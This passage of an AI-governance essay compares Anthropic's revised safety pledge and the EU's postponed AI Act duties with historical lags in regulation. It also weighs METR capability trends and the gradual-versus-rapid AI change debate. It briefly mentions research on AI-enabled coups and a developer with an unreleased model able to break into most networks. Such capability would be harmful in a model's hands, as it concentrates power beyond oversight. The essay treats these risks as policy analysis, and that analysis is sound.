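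The English landlords after the Black Death, who each raised wages when their neighbours did, are a closer comparison to this case than the 2008 model. That model does not fit very well, because no outside group had taken power from Anthropic that it then won back. Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and only while it keeps a significant lead. The promise therefore applies when a delay would hurt Anthropic least. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors if all of them can show that their most capable models are safe.

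Anthropic can still delay when it wants to. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable but said the company had to slow down. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real concession. Investors did not seem to mind. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) reports that the shares rose about 7 percent, although rumours of a breakthrough in codebreaking may have contributed.

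The delay is evidence of what the company's present leaders want. The old pledge was supposed to bind the company even if they changed their minds, and it failed because the company could rewrite it. California's SB 53 does not fully solve this, because a developer may change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Williams and Freund argued in March that if the problem was collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei now proposes a law that would let regulators block both the release and the internal training of dangerous models. He also wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The difference shows roughly how much longer the company is willing to wait if its competitors have to wait too.

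### Europe's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

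The European Commission gave late technical standards as its reason for the postponement. Companies would have had to comply before they knew what compliance involved, and several governments had not yet chosen a regulator. This was a serious problem, as the steamboat inspectors of 1838 had shown when they certified boilers without a test. But dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had also asked for a two-year delay in July 2025. Civil rights groups opposed the postponement.

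Acemoglu and Robinson's argument fits this case better than Anthropic's, because companies that sell hiring software know what the duties will cost them, while applicants whom the software rejects unfairly may never learn that a law would have protected them.

The EU did set fixed dates, and it kept its separate rules for developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. If the standards are ready by December 2027, Europe will have lost sixteen months. If the standards are late again, companies can make the same argument for another delay, and will have had more time to build their businesses around systems that do not comply.

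## How far these precedents carry over to advanced AI

Anyone who learns about power shifts from famous reforms will overestimate how often the law catches up. A reform leaves behind a statute, anniversaries and biographies of the people who fought for it, but historians have much less to write about when power shifts and the law stays the same. British schoolchildren still learn about the Reform Act of 1832, while few people will remember in fifty years that the European Union postponed its requirements for high-risk AI.

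### The trouble with famous cases

Studying only the cases where the law was reformed can make disasters seem more likely to bring reform than they are. Suppose that power shifted a hundred times, that legislatures rebuilt the law after ten of those shifts, and that a disaster came before nine of the ten reforms. Suppose disasters also followed 60 of the 90 shifts after which nobody changed the law. Legislatures then acted after 9 of 69 disasters (13 percent) and in 1 of the 31 cases without a disaster (3 percent). Disasters made reform more likely, but most were not followed by reform. For example, Congress passed a law soon after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded in 1838, but it had passed none after the *Helen McGregor* exploded eight years earlier.

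Hindsight makes past choices look easier than they were. General Groves's comparison of Soviet industry to an oxcart looks foolish now because the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but nobody could have known in 1946 that it would. Many Whigs presented the Reform Act of 1832 as a final settlement, and it looks like a step towards democracy only because later Parliaments extended the vote further.

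There are also very few cases. Ikenberry's theory of postwar settlements rests on three. Four yes-or-no conditions that might explain whether a settlement lasts can combine in sixteen ways, so three cases would leave at least thirteen combinations unobserved.

With so much room for interpretation, people can usually find a precedent for what they already want. Dalrymple, who wants governments to control AI companies, chose the East India Company. OpenAI's leaders, who wanted inspections and audits, chose the International Atomic Energy Agency. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes a related mistake, the "analogy trap", in which lawmakers who think of AI as a product turn to safety certificates and liability, while those who think of it as a platform turn to content moderation. Similarly, US tax authorities treated Bitcoin and other digital assets as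 property, while one regulator treated them as commodities and another sometimes treated them as securities.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) uses late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany to show what can happen when institutions fail to adjust to economic upheaval. Liu is unusually open about choosing these cases because they are clear examples, and says that neither shows how often such failures happen.

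### Choosing cases by the power shift

A fairer comparison would select cases by the shift in power before looking at what happened to the law. A researcher could define a shift in advance, for instance as one company taking no more than thirty years to gain control of something that most businesses or the government needed. She would list every case that met the definition, record whether lawmakers rebuilt the law, patched it or left it alone, and look for conditions that distinguish the three outcomes.

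Such a list would include cases that rarely appear in books about reform. Western Union controlled most American telegraph lines from 1866, and newspapers, banks and railroads depended on it, but Congress did not bring telegraph rates under federal regulation until 1910. From the late 1950s shipping containers threatened dockworkers' bargaining power because loading ships took far fewer workers. In 1960 the dockworkers' union on the US West Coast signed a private contract accepting new machinery in return for pensions and guarantees of work, protections that a statute might otherwise have provided.

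Some of the better historical evidence already includes places where the supposed cause was present and the result was not. The plague struck both western and eastern Europe, and Brenner asked why similar losses of population had such different results. Aidt and Franck compared constituencies near the Swing riots with others that saw none. But historians still chose to study the plague and the Reform Act because they were important.

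One weakness of the method is that researchers who know how a case ended may judge the original shift larger or smaller than it looked at the time. Measures such as market share help, as do records of what people feared before they knew the outcome. Nobody can yet say how AI would score on such a list.

### How long effective law has taken

The table compares three technologies. Each choice of date is open to argument, so the reason for it stands beside it.

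| | First widespread use | First statute | First effective statute | Years from use to effective law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steamboats | About 1820, when some 70 worked the western rivers | 1838, the first federal inspections | 1852, the first act with a measurable effect on explosions | 32 |
| US railroads | About 1850, when the network reached some 9,000 miles | 1887, the first federal regulation of rates | 1906, when the Interstate Commerce Commission could set maximum rates | 56 |
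| Nuclear weapons | 1945, when the United States used two | 1946, when Congress put American bomb production under a civilian commission | 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect | 25 |

States had regulated steamboats and railroads earlier, but they could not control journeys across state lines. Nuclear weapons never came into widespread use, so the table measures the wait from their first use. It also treats a treaty as a statute, because no legislature can bind other countries. Counting the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests as the first effective rule would shorten the wait to 18 years.

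The table can't show how long effective law usually takes, because it leaves out technologies that never got any. Among the technologies it includes, effective law often came long after the first statute. The gap was 14 years for steamboats, 19 for railroads and 24 for nuclear weapons.

### Forty-two doublings

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or roughly every four months. Congress passed the first two steamboat acts 14 years apart. At the rate METR found, the time horizon would double about 40 times in 14 years.

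The newest measurement is in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would double almost 47 times in 14 years.

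These numbers are not a forecast, because the trend will slow down or stop being meaningful long before forty-two doublings. That many doublings would multiply the starting point by about 4.4 trillion. A model that handles a week's work today would then handle a task needing 88 billion years of human work, about what everyone now employed in the world does in 25 years. The arithmetic is more useful over shorter periods. The EU postponed its main high-risk duties by sixteen months, which is four doublings, enough to lengthen the tasks a model can handle from one week to sixteen.

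### Why task length does not measure power

A time horizon measures how hard a task is and does not directly measure how long a model can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks in its earlier suite were mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had answers a computer could check. The human times came from skilled people who were new to the project, so an experienced employee might be much faster. The estimates are also imprecise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours.

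METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse where success depended on judgment. One task asked them to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

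Results from everyday work are lower still. OpenAI and Google have published how often their models complete real tasks inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that the models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools. On METR's benchmark, one model had reached four hours at the same success rate early in the year. If performance on real work improved as fast as on the benchmark, even a hundredfold gap would close within seven doublings, or 28 months. But Naam finds that at OpenAI it improved much more slowly between June and October.

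Power comes from controlling something that others need, so even a perfect measure of task length would not measure it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a British system for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly flagged about 200,000 claims. A clerk could have checked each one in far less than a week. The system mattered because the government used it to decide whom to investigate, and claimants had no real way to challenge it. A much more capable model on a researcher's computer has no such effect until someone gives it access to a bank, an army or a government department.

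### AI as a fourth actor

Earlier technologies such as boilers changed what people could do, but they could not argue with inspectors or help write the laws that governed them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, beside people, the state and companies. They count something as an actor if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions and have no easy way to bypass or override it. For example, a customer whose bank account is frozen because of a fraud detector has to respond to a decision that perhaps no employee made. Markets fail the test because a price comes from many separate decisions rather than one organised source.

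The claim is about how AI functions in society, so it doesn't depend on AI being conscious or having legal rights. Courts can similarly hold a company responsible without thinking it has a mind.

In their account, an AI system differs from a government, which voters can remove, and a company, which customers can leave, in that its authority comes only from people relying on its answers. If it fails, it cannot restore their trust by apologising and promising to reform. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled. The algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments.

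They propose a division of power modelled on James Madison's plan for the US constitution. Local communities could refuse to have AI systems used in their area, and permission for AI to make decisions would expire unless someone renewed it. A central body could demand evidence, and the law would reserve some decisions, such as criminal sentences, for people.

The test for an actor seems too broad. Traffic lights would pass it, since drivers plan around them, treat a red light as an instruction and cannot easily override it, but constitutional theory does not need to account for traffic lights. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that set AI apart, such as decisions that even its designers cannot fully explain. The exam algorithm was an actor by their account, yet ministers held the power throughout, because the government chose the algorithm and dropped it within days of the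 results.

Calling a system an actor could also help its owner avoid blame. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a claim from a man whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that their framework does not settle who should be responsible for harm.

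The comparison with Madison has a further problem. He expected officeholders to resist one another because each would want to protect his own office's powers. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues give examples of how AI might "check" people and the state, but these include manipulating choices and spreading misinformation. These two are harms to prevent and have little in common with a veto or a court ruling. People, governments and companies all have reason to limit AI systems, but it is much less clear why anyone should want AI systems to limit them.

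Still, treating AI as an actor is useful for systems that do things nobody ordered, because a regulator then has to study how the system behaves as well as what its owner intended. It also suggests that the history of controlling organisations may be a better guide to AI agents than the history of regulating machines such as boilers. The East India Company petitioned Parliament, and its allies there voted on its future, whereas no earlier machine lobbied a legislature. But the company acted through people, who could testify against it or go to prison. The threat of prison would not deter an AI agent, and a developer can run thousands of copies of one.

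### Gradual adaptation or rapid change

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect institutions to have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call AI "normal" because they see it as a technology like electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, rather than as a separate species. A review in Jotwell sets out the three stages behind their argument. A company makes a better language model (invention), and someone builds a legal research tool with it (innovation). Law firms then learn to use the tool (diffusion), which takes much longer. In slides of the same title, Narayanan writes that the transformative effects will arrive "over decades" and that policymakers should make society more resilient and help useful applications spread.

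The history of electricity supports this view. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Some twenty years later they supplied about half. Owners had to redesign their factories before they gained much from the motors.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to do research itself and to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Each year, the computing used to train the best models grows about 4.5-fold, and better algorithms make each unit of it about three times as effective. They argue that once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort will grow at a rate closer to that of AI.

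MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology could speed up while people think no faster than before and many institutions keep fixed schedules. If everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course in less time. But suppose technology had advanced ten times as fast after 1838 while Congress still took 14 years to write a second steamboat act. By the time it passed, engineers would have made 140 years' worth of progress and could have been building nuclear submarines.

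It is hard to say what evidence would settle the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI affects society, whatever the particular effects turn out to be. They call this a very weak claim, and it is hard to refute because it is compatible with so many outcomes. But their argument depends on slow diffusion, so it would be seriously weakened if organisations handed important work to each new model within weeks and AI's effects on society kept pace with its capabilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument would be seriously weakened if AI did most research but technology advanced no faster because laboratories, chip factories or clinical trials held it back. They already accept that progress will be slower in fields that need expensive experiments.

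Some evidence now favours rapid change in AI research itself. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best estimate was that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

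Tom Davidson, who also co-wrote the paper on AI-enabled coups, now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner than he did before (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He has become only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow it down.

None of this shows that the rest of the economy will change as quickly. But *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that gradual early effects do not prove that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that machines able to do most human work would be highly abnormal even if they took decades to spread.

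Both sides could be right about different kinds of power. Railroads gained power over farmers as the network spread, so miles of track were a fair guide to the problem. The atomic bomb changed relations between states when one country had only a handful of bombs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a group of experts who expect the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI to gain a similar advantage over everyone else. Slow adoption gives legislators time if AI mainly threatens jobs and wages, but it would not limit the power of a developer with an unreleased model that could break into most computer networks.

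### Whether AI could help governments keep up

Governments could also act faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to build AI tools now for negotiating agreements and advising decision-makers, and to remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use them. They expect this to help only partly, because people would still have to understand the advice and follow official timetables. For example, a key American meeting on the Pfizer vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice.

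How much AI could speed up lawmaking depends on which steps cause the delay. An Arizona legislator used ChatGPT to draft part of a 2024 state law on deepfakes, but drafting rarely caused the long delays in the historical cases. In March 1933 Congress received an emergency banking bill, passed it and sent it to the president in a single day. Other steps, such as accepting that the first inspections did not work, took up the 14 years between the steamboat acts.

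Liu divides the delay into three parts: the time before anyone can see a problem, the time before institutions respond, and the time before help reaches those affected. AI could probably shorten the first part most. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while workers keep picking and packing them. Employment statistics would not show this change, because everyone would still have a job. Software that compared work schedules, wages and robot purchases across thousands of warehouses might detect it within weeks, if companies had to report this information.

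AI could also let an agency inspect more often, which makes small fines work better. But the agency would need a model that the company under inspection did not supply. Otherwise it would have the same conflict of interest as when steamboat owners paid their inspectors. It would also need staff who could tell when the model was wrong. The British welfare system made mistakes in many cases at once partly because officials relied on results they could not question.

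Designing a good test may be harder to automate than running it many times. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 had no test that could detect a dangerous boiler, and models did badly at designing good tests for AI in METR's November evaluation. That result could be out of date within a year, and METR's staff may have set a high standard.

Companies and campaigners will have the same AI tools as governments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them with automated software. A language model could now make each fake comment different and attach a plausible legal argument. The agency could use AI to sort the comments, but it might end up no faster than before.

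Legislators can save more time by deciding in advance. Liu wants rules that take effect automatically when a measure crosses a set threshold. For example, a region would receive retraining money once wages or hours fell by a certain amount. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 worked like this, but the Supreme Court struck down its formula in 2013 because the data were decades old. Someone would need to update the automatic thresholds in an AI law much sooner than fifty years after it passed.

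Some delay is also worth keeping. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, thought the president's advisers would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been given only 24 hours to decide. They used the extra days to argue with one another and change their minds. An AI adviser might have laid out the options in minutes, but the human advisers would still have needed time to work out which ones they could accept.
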